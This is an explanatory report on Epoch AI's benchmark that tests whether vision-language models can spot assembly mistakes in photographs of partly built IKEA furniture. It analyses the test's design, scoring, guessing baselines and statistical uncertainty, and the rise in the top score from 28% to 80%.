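# Epoch AI's IKEA Furniture Assembly Benchmark

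## AI models that read pictures, and why furniture is used to test them

The Furniture Assembly Benchmark tests whether AI models can find mistakes in photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% about ten months later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the higher score, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

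Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that studies how AI is developing, published the test (FAB for short). Much of the institute's work involves estimating quantities and prices. One edition of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), includes an estimate of how many AI agents the world's new chips could run, a study of the falling price of AI performance, and trade data that suggest chip smuggling into China through Malaysia. The same edition mentions FAB in half a sentence. Epoch also publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale so that readers can compare models over time.

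A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It loses most of its use once the best models all score near the top, because the few points between them could come from luck or a badly worded question. Researchers call this saturation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Neither test can measure much further improvement. The problem is widespread, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes progress in AI as outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it.

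### Why Epoch keeps making benchmarks

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argued in a 2026 episode of the Epoch AI podcast that saturation is no reason to stop making benchmarks as long as there are things people want AI to do that it can't yet do. On this view, even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release has some value, because it measures what was previously only an impression. Some benchmarks also last longer. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from the end of 2023, took models about two years to saturate. Burnham attributes this partly to the effort that went into it. Experts tried each other's questions, so the makers knew that the chemistry problems were hard for physicists too.

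Burnham also recommended small benchmarks, made quickly and released to see how people respond, and FAB, with its 60 photographs, is about that size. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter article from May, makes the case for using pictures. Reasoning benchmarks used to consist of text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that human experts could finish in a few hours but AI could not do as well. Models have now caught up on most tests of that kind. The article recommends dropping one of these requirements, and "text-only" looks like an easy one to drop. Visual and spatial reasoning (working out the position, orientation and connection of objects) seemed to lag behind reasoning about text, so one person could still make an interesting benchmark in a week.

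According to the article, this lag is hard to state precisely. GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with it, since the model gets nearly every research mathematics problem right but misses a fifth of the furniture items. But percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, and a harder set of mathematics problems or an easier set of photographs would reverse the order of the two scores.

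Epoch's staff disagree about how much to infer from any such score. Burnham's rule is that a model that does well on a benchmark can do tasks like the ones in it, and that anyone who wants to infer more should be careful. Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer, replied on the Epoch AI podcast that it is very hard to say what counts as "like". In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected an AI that could answer GPQA-style questions to affect the economy far more than models had by the time they scored 50%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) offers some reasons for such gaps. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty against earlier models instead of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to the test. When Epoch tried models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, GPT-6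 Astra was one of two leaders, with an average of 65%.

### From photograph to answer

The models tested on FAB are vision-language models, which accept images and text as input and answer in text. These models compute only with numbers, so a photograph has to be converted into numbers that can go in the same sequence as words. Usually, software first cuts the image into a grid of small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. Each square starts as a list of colour values. A vision encoder turns that list into a new list of numbers that represents what the square shows, such as an edge or a dark spot on pale wood, taking the surrounding squares into account. Another component then converts these new lists into the format the language model uses for text. The results are called image tokens, and they correspond to the text tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up a written question.

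The size of the squares matters for furniture because important details can be smaller than a single square. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into 16-pixel squares, yields 4,096 of them, and many models then merge neighbouring squares to save computation. If a panel 800 millimetres long spans 800 pixels of the photograph, a 5-millimetre hole, a common size for shelf pins, is about 5 pixels wide, less than a third of the width of a square. The position of that hole may show whether the panel is the right way round. The encoder has to preserve it along with everything else in the square, and if the software shrinks a large photograph before cutting it up, the hole can disappear.

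The language model receives the tokens of the manual, the photograph and the question as one long sequence, which it processes through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers that represent a token with information from other tokens. The tokens for a hole in the photograph can therefore use information from the part of the manual that shows the same hole. The design does not guarantee that the model will match the right parts. It must learn to do this in training, from examples that may have included few furniture manuals or many.

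The model then produces its output one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. Recent models write out their reasoning before answering. With a half-built shelf, the model might go through the panels in turn and describe which way a groove faces in the drawing and in the photograph. Writing this down lets the model do more computation and use the results of earlier steps in later ones. This cannot recover detail that the encoder lost, although some systems can crop and enlarge part of an image midway and process it again. The written reasoning also does not reliably show how the model reached its answer, so a plausible account of finding a misplaced panel does not prove that the model found it that way.

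All of these computations depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and look inside it. A closed-weight model, such as GPT-6 Astra, is available only through its developer or the developer's partners. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT, its own programming interface and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. Outsiders can score the model's answers but cannot trace whether a wrong answer began with a hole that the encoder blurred or with a bad inference several steps later. Developers of closed-weight models also publish little about their designs, so the steps above describe the common scheme, and GPT-6 Astra may differ from it.

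### Reading an IKEA manual

IKEA's manuals contain almost no words, so the company can use the same booklet in many countries. They show each step in line drawings, with arrows for movement and a count of the screws or dowels needed. In *IKEA-Bench*, a test of how well models match such diagrams to video, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) treat the gap between schematic drawings and realistic images as the main difficulty. Photographs show the wood grain, shadows, colours and surrounding objects that the drawings mostly leave out, but lack the clean outlines that make parts easy to recognise in the manual.

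Each drawing also has a fixed viewpoint. Someone who has built the furniture facing the other way, or lying on its back, must mentally rotate the drawing to compare the two, and a camera adds another viewpoint. This makes it easy to confuse left and right. The two sides of a bookcase, for instance, can be mirror images that differ only in which edge the holes are closer to. Other cues are just as small, such as a groove for the back panel or an unfinished edge that should face the wall. A reader who looks only at the overall shape will miss a reversed panel.

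The order of the steps is another difficulty. A drawing for step nine usually shows the whole object after step eight, and the reader has to work out what has changed. A panel put in backwards at step three may cause no trouble until a later part fails to fit, by which time several other parts may have been built over it. The order is not always strict, though. In *IKEA Manuals at Work*, Liu, Eyzaguirre and colleagues matched manuals to internet videos and found more than one assembly sequence for 25% of the furniture objects. Some people put the left leg on first and some the right. A missing leg on a half-built table might therefore be a mistake or might be the builder's next step, and the manual alone won't always show which.

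### Robots and flat-pack furniture

Roboticists worked with flat-pack furniture well before anyone tested language models on it. In 2013 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built IkeaBot, a pair of cooperating robots with specialised tools that could assemble LACK side tables without instructions. According to Ackerman's *Robots Continue Attempting to Master Ikea Furniture Assembly*, IkeaBot reasoned about how to use every available part and hole, which led it almost by default to the design IKEA had intended. In 2018 a group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used two off-the-shelf industrial arms to assemble the frame of a STEFAN chair from scattered parts. The job took about 20 minutes, including 11 minutes of motion planning. It involved more than 50 steps, not counting the seat or the stabilising screws, according to Scientific American's *IKEA-Building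 Robot Conquers Touchy-Feely Challenge*. The robot planned its own motions, but its engineers had programmed the order of the steps. They focused on perception, planning and control and left what they called high-level reasoning for later.

The Economist's *IKEA furniture and the limits of AI* used the Singapore chair to illustrate Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do well at abstract work that people find hard, such as board games and calculus, and badly at physical jobs that people find easy, such as crossing a cluttered room. The magazine attributed this to evolution, since natural selection has worked on movement for an extremely long time, while chess is less than 2,000 years old. It also complained that the AI systems of the day applied their rules blindly, with no human-like understanding and no ability to improvise. FAB bears on this complaint much more than on the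 paradox. A model that can find a reversed panel in a photograph of a half-built shelf has some of the everyday competence that The Economist found missing, but it can't physically assemble the shelf.

Work on physical assembly also continued. *Hate Assembling IKEA Furniture?* (Corbett, 2019) described a robot that the company Vicarious AI had programmed to read visual instruction manuals and build things from them. *FurnitureBench* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turned furniture assembly into a standard test for robots, using eight 3D-printable models. It listed long-range planning, dexterous control and visual perception as requirements for the task. Robots are now common in industry, but Epoch AI notes that most of the more than one million robots Amazon has deployed have limited autonomy.

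### Understanding, checking and doing

Assembling furniture takes several abilities, and a machine can have some without the others. Understanding the instructions means working out from the manual which part goes where, and when. Checking the work means comparing the actual object with the instructions to tell whether it is right and, if not, where it went wrong. Doing the work means picking up the parts and joining them. IkeaBot and the Singapore arms could do the work without reading a manual.

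Epoch's staff tried more than one of these before they settled on FAB. In a test that Epoch AI described in May 2026, they laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA kit, gave models the manual and asked in which step each piece first appears. This tested understanding, and the best models scored around 40%. Epoch had no firm human baseline, but light experiments suggested that people could finish in well under half an hour. Another attempt was closer to actual assembly. In Ethnos' *AI vs IKEA* (2026), a Greek newspaper's retelling of a Fast Company interview, Burnham recalls that the researchers acted as the AI's robot, asking it what to do and following its directions almost to the letter. The results were often chaotic. Burnham preferred an idea from a colleague, Ament, to have the model find the mistakes.

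Checking an assembly depends only partly on understanding the manual. A model could notice a gap between two panels or an upside-down drawer front just from knowing what furniture generally looks like. So a good score on FAB is weaker evidence that a model understands the drawings than it first appears. A model might also understand every drawing and still fail because it could not make out the holes in the photograph.

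The ability to check a step is even less closely linked to the ability to carry it out. A robot or a person at work checks constantly, much of the time by touch. Ross Knepper, who worked on IkeaBot, told Scientific American that his robots had relied on vision to get a peg into a hole, whereas the Singapore robot felt whether the peg had gone in. A photograph doesn't contain that information, and a loose screw can look exactly like a tight one. Speed also matters. According to gen-ai.news, Epoch considers GPT-6 Astra too slow to serve as a live assistant, so for now it would suit someone who stops, takes a picture and waits for the answer before continuing.

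## How the Epoch test works: photographs, deliberate mistakes and scoring

According to Ethnos, Epoch's staff began work on FAB at a company gathering. They first tried acting as the model's robot, then settled on a proposal from Aiden Ament, a researcher on the benchmarking team, to have the model look for mistakes in furniture that people had built.

The robot version is closer to real assembly, but it would make an awkward benchmark. Someone would have to build the furniture again for every new model, and the result would depend partly on that person. If the model says to attach a side panel that fits two ways round, the person has to pick one, and a lucky choice hides the gap in the instruction. An early mistake can also ruin every later step, so two models might both fail to assemble the furniture even though one understood far more of the manual. With photographs, the staff need to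 build each piece only once and can show every later model the same pictures.

The labelled-parts task that Epoch AI described in May had the same advantage. It also came from a staff offsite, perhaps the same one. In FAB, the model has to judge someone's work, which the May task didn't require.

Ament and Burnham published their results on 23 September 2026 in a report called *AI has improved significantly at reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly*. The summary on Epoch AI's staff page *Aiden Ament* describes FAB as a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photos from three furniture builds. This description fits the task better than the broader one in Ethnos, which presents FAB as a measure of how intelligent the models really are.

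### Three pieces of furniture

According to *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA* (Pastor, 2026), the staff bought three pieces of IKEA furniture, started to assemble them, and occasionally made mistakes on purpose. They photographed the results and showed the photographs to various models along with the manual. The 60 photographs average 20 per build, though the split may be uneven.

Epoch AI's summary leaves out the names of the products, the number of photographs showing correct assembly, the wording of the question, the grading rule and the number of times each model took the test. The product names would help readers judge the difficulty, since a chest of drawers with many parts that look almost alike offers more chances to go wrong than a table with four identical legs.

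Pastor's example of a mistake is a part fitted the wrong way round. A builder can also swap two similar panels, put a screw in the neighbouring hole or leave something out. Some mistakes are harder to find than others. A raw chipboard edge at the front of a white shelf is easy to see, but a bracket that sits one hole too low may only show up if you count the holes. A model's score therefore depends partly on the mix of mistakes that the staff chose. That mix may differ from the one ordinary customers produce, because customers tend to go wrong where a drawing is confusing, while staff have to think of a mistake before they can plant it.

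According to Pastor, the staff also sometimes kept building after a mistake so that the faulty step would not always be the last one visible. This makes the test harder, because checking only the newest part isn't enough. A model has to work out which steps the builder has completed and compare each with the manual. Continuing the build also limits which mistakes can appear in these later photographs, since a mistake that stops the next part from fitting would end the build.

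Continuing to build after a mistake can also make the model's task easier. Once the builder has completed several later steps without a part, there is good reason to treat its absence as a mistake and not just a different order of work. But later parts can cover a mistake completely, so that the photograph shows at most indirect signs of it, such as a gap or a slightly crooked panel. A fair test would have to leave out such photographs or make sure that the indirect signs are enough.

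Because the builders make the mistakes deliberately, they know what they did wrong and when, so nobody has to work it out afterwards from the photographs. The answer key could still miss accidental mistakes. A builder who reverses a shelf on purpose in step 4 may have reversed another one in step 2 without noticing. A model that reports step 2 would then be right but lose the mark. A second person comparing the photographs with the manual would probably catch most of these cases. The test is small enough that even a few errors in the key matter. If three of the 60 answers were wrong, a model that made no errors would score 95%. Stewart's newsletter also announced Benchmark Reviews, a project in which Epoch audits the quality of other people's AI benchmarks.

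### How many photographs show correct assembly

Accounts of the test conflict on whether all the photographs show mistakes. According to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a Chinese news item, the 60 photographs show furniture that the staff deliberately assembled wrongly. In Pastor's account, the mistakes are occasional, and the model first has to decide whether the assembly is right.

Pastor's version is more believable. The DoNews item carries a disclaimer that an AI model generated its text, and asking whether the assembly is correct would be of little use if the answer were always no. The DoNews sentence may also oversimplify a true statement. If the staff made deliberate mistakes in all three builds, all 60 photographs show furniture that was misassembled at some stage, but the early ones could have been taken before the first mistake.

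Even so, occasional mistakes can appear in most of the photographs. Suppose a builder takes 20 steps, photographs the furniture after each, reverses a panel in step 8 and never corrects it. The first seven photographs show correct assembly and the other 13 show the mistake. Three builds like this would give 21 correct photographs out of 60, or 35%. If the mistake came in step 4 instead, only nine would be correct, or 15%. If the builder undid each mistake after photographing it, the share of correct photographs would be higher, possibly well above half. Pastor's "from time to time" could describe any of these cases.

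The share matters because only the correct photographs test whether a model reports a mistake when there is none. Without them, a model could call every photograph faulty without lowering its score. Such a model would be a poor assistant, since people would take apart sound furniture on its advice. A single percentage also combines missed mistakes with false alarms. On a test with 15 correct photographs and 45 faulty ones, a model that recognises all 15 correct ones and finds 33 of the mistakes gets 48 out of 60. A model that finds all 45 mistakes but raises false alarms on 12 of the correct photographs gets the same score, though most people would much rather use the first model at home.

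### One photograph from question to grade

For each item the model receives the photograph, IKEA's official manual, a tool that enlarges parts of the image and a Python interpreter, according to Pastor. The interpreter runs short programs that the model writes.

The enlarging tool could restore small details that are lost when the software shrinks a large photograph. For instance, a shelf-pin hole 20 pixels across in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is only about 5 pixels across when the photograph is shrunk to a width of 1,024. If the model crops a region 1,000 pixels wide from the original, the hole is 20 pixels across again, which is wider than one of the square patches that many vision encoders use. This only works if the tool has access to the original, because enlarging the shrunken copy adds no detail.

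With Python, a model could also measure the distances between holes and compare their ratios with those in the drawing, mirror a picture of the manual so that it faces the same way as the furniture, or brighten a dark corner. FAB partly measures whether a model tries these things, so the scores apply to a model with its tools. The same model might do worse in a chat window without them.

The following example, invented for this report, shows how the parts of the test fit together. A small bookcase takes ten steps to build. In step 4, the builder attaches the middle shelf backwards, with its unfinished edge facing forward. The builder carries on, attaches the second side panel in step 6, and then photographs the bookcase from the front left. The model gets the photograph, the manual and a question asking whether the person has followed the manual correctly so far and, if not, in which step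 they went wrong. The correct answer is "no, step 4".

To answer, the model has to work out which step the build has reached. Both side panels are on and the top is missing, which matches the drawing for step 6. The drawing shows the bookcase from the right, so the model has to allow for the different viewpoint when comparing the two. The middle shelf has a brown front edge, while the bottom panel's is white. The brown could be a shadow, so the model enlarges that area and finds the rough texture of chipboard. It goes back to the manual step that attaches this shelf, checks which edge should face forward, and answers that the builder went wrong in step 4. Pastor reports that GPT-6 Astra needs about three minutes per photograph for the real items.

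Several imperfect answers are possible here, and the grade depends on the rule:

- A model answers "wrong, step 6", because it believes that the side panel is upside down. It has noticed correctly that the assembly is faulty, but for a reason that doesn't exist.
- A model describes the reversed shelf perfectly but misreads the manual and calls it step 5.
- A model answers "step 4" because it thinks the builder used the wrong screws there.

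If only the step number counts, the model that found the mistake but misread the manual gets no credit, and the model whose answer was about screws gets full credit. If the model has to describe the faulty part, those two results are reversed. If the verdict alone were enough, all three would pass. Pastor describes the task as deciding whether the furniture is right and, if it is not, finding the error, which suggests that a correct verdict on a faulty photograph isn't enough for credit.

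A step number is more practical than a description because a program can compare it with the answer key. Epoch used step numbers in the labelled-parts task and listed easy grading as one of that task's features. With descriptions, a person or another AI model has to decide whether "the shelf is backwards" means the same as "the raw edge faces the front". That is usually easy to judge, but it adds a source of error, and a generous grader might accept an answer as vague as "the middle section looks off".

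Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer differently when shown the same photograph twice. Testers often run the whole set several times and average the results, but the published scores don't show whether Epoch did this. The scores of 28% and 80% could come from a single run, since 17 photographs out of 60 rounds to 28% and 48 is exactly 80%, but they could equally be averages of several runs.

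### What a model could score by guessing

A guessing baseline is the score a model would get without looking at the pictures. For FAB, it depends mainly on the share of photographs that show correct assembly. A model that always answers "correct" gets only those photographs right, so its score equals that share. With 15 correct photographs out of 60, it scores 25%.

A model could also always answer "wrong" and guess the step. If q is the chance of guessing the right step, this strategy scores (1 − c) × q. With ten steps to choose from, q is 10%, and the model would score 7.5% on the same set of photographs. Switching between the two strategies at random doesn't help, because the expected score lies between theirs. Always answering "correct" scores higher unless c is below q / (1 + q). In this example, that means below about 9%, or fewer than six of the 60 photographs.

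The table gives the results for several possible shares. It assumes that there are ten steps to choose from and that a model earns a mark for a faulty photograph only if it names the right one. The last column is for a model that does look at the pictures and can always tell when something is wrong, but cannot tell which step is at fault.

| Correct photographs | Always answers "correct" | Always answers "wrong" and guesses the step | Always knows whether there is a mistake, but guesses the step |
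|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 of 60 | 15% | 8.5% | 23.5% |
| 15 of 60 | 25% | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| 21 of 60 | 35% | 6.5% | 41.5% |
| 30 of 60 | 50% | 5% | 55% |

GPT-6 Astra's 80% is well above every score in the table, so under these assumptions the model must have located many of the mistakes. The 28% from November 2025 is much harder to interpret. If every photograph shows a mistake, it is nearly three times what guessing would yield. If 15 photographs show correctly assembled furniture, it is barely better than answering "correct" every time, and if 21 do, it is worse. Even that wouldn't prove the earlier model was guessing, because it might have found a fair number of mistakes and lost marks by reporting others in correctly assembled furniture.

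If the verdict alone earned a point, the baseline would be much higher, because always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%. With 15 correct photographs, always answering "wrong" would score 75%, and GPT-6 Astra's score would look far less impressive.

Treating all ten steps as equally likely is also a simplification. In the hypothetical bookcase example, the builder has completed only six steps, so a guesser who knew this would have a one in six chance. Some steps are also more likely than others to contain the mistake. IKEA's manuals are public, and a model that has read one can identify the panels that are easy to reverse without seeing any photograph.

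Mistakes that stay in place through a long build create a further complication. In the 20-step example above, where the builder reverses a panel in step 8, the right answer for 13 of the 20 photographs is "step 8". A model that had learned this from its training data could score 65% on that build without using the photographs, an advantage unavailable to a model that is seeing them for the first time and answering each one separately. Epoch could check for both problems by giving models the manual and the question but no photograph, and counting their correct answers.

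## The rise from 28% to 80% and how much it shows

According to Pastor, the best model on FAB in November 2025 was "Claude 4.5", at 28%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 80% in September 2026. Several Anthropic models are numbered 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released on 29 September 2025, according to a table from Epoch AI, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November. Opus seems more likely, since it was the stronger model and came out in the month Pastor gives for the score. But November could also be when Epoch ran the test, in which case the model could be Sonnet.

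Other models held the lead in between. Pastor reproduces Epoch's chart of scores over time and mentions earlier leaders in the plural, but gives figures only for the first and last scores. The intermediate scores would help to explain the rise. Gains of five or ten points with each new release would look like the steady improvement that models show on most tests, but if the record was still, say, 45% when GPT-6 Astra arrived, OpenAI probably changed something that matters for this task in particular.

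The 80% figure is also from September, and AI companies have released stronger models since, including Google's Gemini 4. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some newer models have made large gains on other spatial tasks. Stevenson (2026) reports in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* that Fable 5.2 nearly doubled its predecessor's score on a test of computer-aided design. Current models may therefore be able to score above 80% on the IKEA benchmark.

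Some headlines wrongly suggest that the models assembled furniture. Epoch's staff did all the building, and the models looked for mistakes in photographs. The Ethnos headline says researchers got AI to assemble furniture, although the article correctly describes a search for mistakes. The DoNews title reports 80% accuracy in a "furniture assembly test", which is easy to misread in the same way, as is the benchmark's own name. gen-ai.news describes the task correctly, but its headline says GPT-6 Astra tells you "exactly" where you went wrong, which overstates the accuracy of a model that fails on one photograph in five.

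### The mistakes that remain

No model got every photograph right, according to Ethnos. GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, with 12 wrong answers out of 60, down from 43 for the leader in November. Epoch doesn't categorize the 12 errors in its summary. As examples of what a model has to look for, gen-ai.news gives a bracket that faces the wrong way and a panel fitted out of sequence, but it doesn't say that GPT-6 Astra missed either.

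A breakdown by build could change how useful the 80% makes the model look. If each build supplied 20 photographs and all 12 wrong answers came from one build, the model would have scored 100% on two pieces of furniture and 40% on the third. Someone who owned the third piece would have little use for the model. With four wrong answers in each build, it would be a fairly good checker for any of the three pieces.

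It would also help to know whether the model fails on the same 12 photographs each time. Repeated failure on one photograph points to something the model can't see or work out, or to an error in the answer key. If the failures vary between runs, the model can do the task but not reliably, and taking the most common answer from three runs might raise the score.

### What 60 photographs can establish

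Suppose that both scores come from single runs, so that the two models got 17 and 48 photographs right. Another 60 photographs of equal difficulty would have produced somewhat different scores, just by luck. A confidence interval is the range of true scores compatible with a measured score, given how few items the test has. For percentages, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, which works well in small samples. If p is the score and n the number of items, the ends of the interval are

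(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval. For 48 out of 60, the formula gives a range from 68% to 88%. For 17 out of 60, it gives 19% to 41%. The two ranges are far apart, so luck in the choice of photographs is a very poor explanation for the rise.

This calculation treats the 60 photographs as independent, but they show only three pieces of furniture. If a model misreads the drawing of a drawer runner, it may get every later photograph of that chest of drawers wrong. Similarly, if an assembly mistake stays in place through several photographs, the model can make the same error on each one. The 60 photographs therefore provide less evidence than photographs of 60 different pieces of furniture would.

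The design effect measures how much less information photographs of the same build carry than independent ones. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of photographs per build and r is the correlation between a model's results on two photographs from the same build. Even a small correlation has a large effect. A model that scores 80% would get both photographs in a pair right 64% of the time if its results were unrelated, and 65.6% of the time if the correlation were 0.1. That difference is too small to notice by looking at the results. But with 20 photographs per build, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 60 photographs carry about as much information as 21 independent ones.

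The true correlation could be lower or higher than 0.1. The table shows how the intervals widen as it grows.

| Correlation within a build | Equivalent number of independent photographs | 95% interval for the 28% score | 95% interval for the 80% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 19–41% | 68–88% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 14–50% | 59–92% |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 11–56% | 52–94% |

The intervals still don't touch at a correlation of 0.1, and they begin to overlap at about 0.17. But checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a strict test, and it ignores that both models saw the same photographs. GPT-6 Astra got 31 more of them right. It was wrong on only 12, so the earlier model can have been right on at most 12 that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. In that worst case, only GPT-6 Astra was right on 43 photographs, and only the earlier model was right on 12. If the models were equally good and the photographs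 independent, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

If the photographs are split roughly evenly among the three builds, the gain can't come from a single piece of furniture. A build with 20 photographs can add at most 20 correct answers, and only if the earlier model got none of them right, so at least 11 must come from the other two builds.

The models did improve at this task, but how much they improved is far less certain. If the two scores are treated as independent and the correlation of 0.1 is used, the 95% interval for the 52-point rise runs from about 26 to 78 points. "Nearly tripled", the kind of phrase DoNews uses, is more precise than the data justify, because a true rise from 35% to 70% would also fit them well enough.

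### Small gaps between the leading models

The same arithmetic gives much weaker support for comparisons between models close together in the ranking. A hypothetical rival scoring 75% would trail GPT-6 Astra by three photographs. Even with no correlation, the rival's interval would run from 63% to 84% and cover most of GPT-6 Astra's.

Comparing the models photograph by photograph still doesn't establish which is better. In the most favourable case for GPT-6 Astra, the two models agree on 57 photographs and it wins the other three. If two equally good models disagreed on three photographs, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time. To pass the usual 5% significance threshold, a model would need to lead by at least six photographs, or ten percentage points, and six would be enough only if the other model won none.

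The best score out of many also tends to be inflated by luck. If five models all had a true score of 75% and their luck was independent, the highest measured score would be around 81% on average. Some of the top model's lead may therefore be luck that would not repeat in a second test. This affects the 28% as well, since it was also the best score at the time, so the size of the rise changes little.

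### Three pieces of furniture

None of these intervals says much about furniture that Epoch didn't buy. For that question, the sample has a size of three.

Suppose GPT-6 Astra scored 70%, 80% and 90% on the three builds, for an average of 80%. Even with scores this close, the standard 95% interval for the average would run from 55% to beyond 100%. The calculation multiplies the standard error by 4.3, compared with about 2 for a large sample, because three scores give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between pieces of furniture. If the scores were 60%, 85% and 95%, the average would still be 80%, but the interval would start at 35%.

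Even the direction of the change is hard to establish from three pieces of furniture. If newer models were no better than older ones on furniture in general, and each piece were equally likely to favour either, the newer model would still win on all three one time in eight. The improvement probably does extend to other furniture, since it is hard to think of a reason why a model would get so much better at three ordinary pieces and no better at a fourth. But the score on a fourth piece is hard to predict, because a wardrobe with sliding doors and 60 steps could be far harder than anything in the test, and a stool could be far easier.

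More photographs of the same three pieces would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 photographs per build would be only as informative as about 30 independent ones in total, compared with 21 now. Photographing 20 pieces of furniture three times each would take a lot more building, but those 60 photographs would be equivalent to 50 independent ones.

### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models trail closed-weight models on FAB by about seven months, according to Epoch AI. Researchers measure such a lag by finding when a closed-weight model first reached an open-weight model's score. For example, if an open-weight model released in July scored 50%, and the first closed-weight model to reach 50% came out the previous December, the lag would be seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) made this kind of comparison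 in days for models released since 2024. As of 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed-weight models and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

DoNews applies the seven-month figure to Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family from the Chinese company Moonshot. An AI model generated the DoNews text, so this is weak evidence. The attribution may be correct if Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model Epoch tested, but Epoch's summary refers to open-weight models in general, and its figure could be an average over several. DoNews also gives no score for Kimi K3.

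As a rough estimate, the best open-weight model scored about 44%. The record would have been at that level in late February 2026, seven months before the September report, if it had risen in a straight line from 28% to 80%, by 5.2 points a month. The record surely rose in steps, so this estimate could be well off. It would also be lower if Epoch counted the seven months back from the open-weight model's release instead of from its own report.

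The estimated lag is also uncertain, because a score of 44% on 60 photographs has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points in either direction, even without any correlation between photographs. At 5.2 points a month, that is nearly two and a half months, so the true lag could be anywhere from about four and a half months to more than nine. Uneven progress can add to the uncertainty. If the closed-weight record stayed flat for four months and then jumped, one more correct photograph could change an open-weight model's apparent lag by four months.

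These margins matter when comparing FAB with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Their longer lag on FAB, seven months, is thin evidence that they are further behind in visual reasoning than in general, although this is plausible and DoNews calls visual reasoning their weak point. Epoch also puts the average gap on the index at 8 points, which would also take seven months to cover at the index's long-run pace of 14 points a year. The four-month figure implies that closed-weight models have recently gained 8 points much faster than that, since a lag in months depends on how fast the leading models were improving as well as on how good the open-weight models are.

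No open-weight model has yet matched GPT-6 Astra's 80%, so the lag for that score is unknown. An average lag over the scores that open-weight models have already matched therefore leaves out the hardest one.

### Three minutes per photograph

GPT-6 Astra took an average of three minutes per photograph, according to Pastor, and earlier leaders took two to ten times as long, or 6 to 30 minutes. DoNews also gives about three minutes but calls it the median, meaning that half of the answers took less time. A few very slow answers can raise the average well above the median. If five photographs took 2, 2, 3, 4 and 19 minutes, the median would be three minutes and the average six. Someone assembling furniture may care more about the occasional long wait than about either figure.

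DoNews adds that GPT-6 Astra was the fastest model. This is more believable if it means the fastest of the strong models, not of every model Epoch tried, since a weak model that hardly reasons can answer in seconds.

Epoch considers this too slow for live help. The assistant that gen-ai.news envisions would watch through a phone camera and point out mistakes as they happen. Many steps in an IKEA manual, such as pushing in eight dowels or turning four cam locks, take a minute or two, so the builder could fit two more parts over a mistake before the warning arrived. Pausing after every step would avoid this, but it would add an hour of waiting for a piece with 20 steps. A live assistant would also have to look at many frames, most of them partly blocked by a hand or a screwdriver, and decide when a step was complete. FAB presents one still photograph at a time, so it doesn't test any of this.

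A three-minute wait is acceptable for an occasional check. Someone who finds at step 15 that the back panel won't slide in would probably wait that long. Earlier models might have taken half an hour.

### Better eyesight

Several things changed between the November 2025 model and GPT-6 Astra, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the rise. One possible cause is better image perception, with the newer model getting more detail from the photograph before it starts to reason. The best evidence for this comes from other tasks. OpenAI reports large gains in computer use, which requires finding small buttons and reading small text in screenshots, and says GPT-6 Astra does such tasks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in about half the time. GPT-6 Astra also ranks well above GPT-5.6 Sol on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which models draw floor plans from photographs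 of apartments.

Neither result measures visual perception alone. A model can get better at using a computer because it plans better, and a floor plan requires the model to work out how rooms connect after it has recognised them. On FAB, an older model that could see details as well as a newer one might also have lost marks because it didn't use the enlarging tool.

Epoch could fairly easily test how much of the rise came from better vision. It could ask both models simple questions about the photographs, such as how many holes are visible along the left edge of a panel or whether a given edge is white or brown. If the older model failed at these, it couldn't have found the mistakes however well it reasoned. Epoch could also give both models a careful written description of each photograph instead of the picture. If the gap between them nearly closed, most of the rise would have come from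 better vision.

### Longer reasoning

Models can also get better answers by reasoning for longer, especially when a task involves comparing a photograph with many drawings. GPT-6 Astra's speed is evidence against this explanation for at least the last part of the rise, because it beat the earlier leaders while taking between a tenth and half as long.

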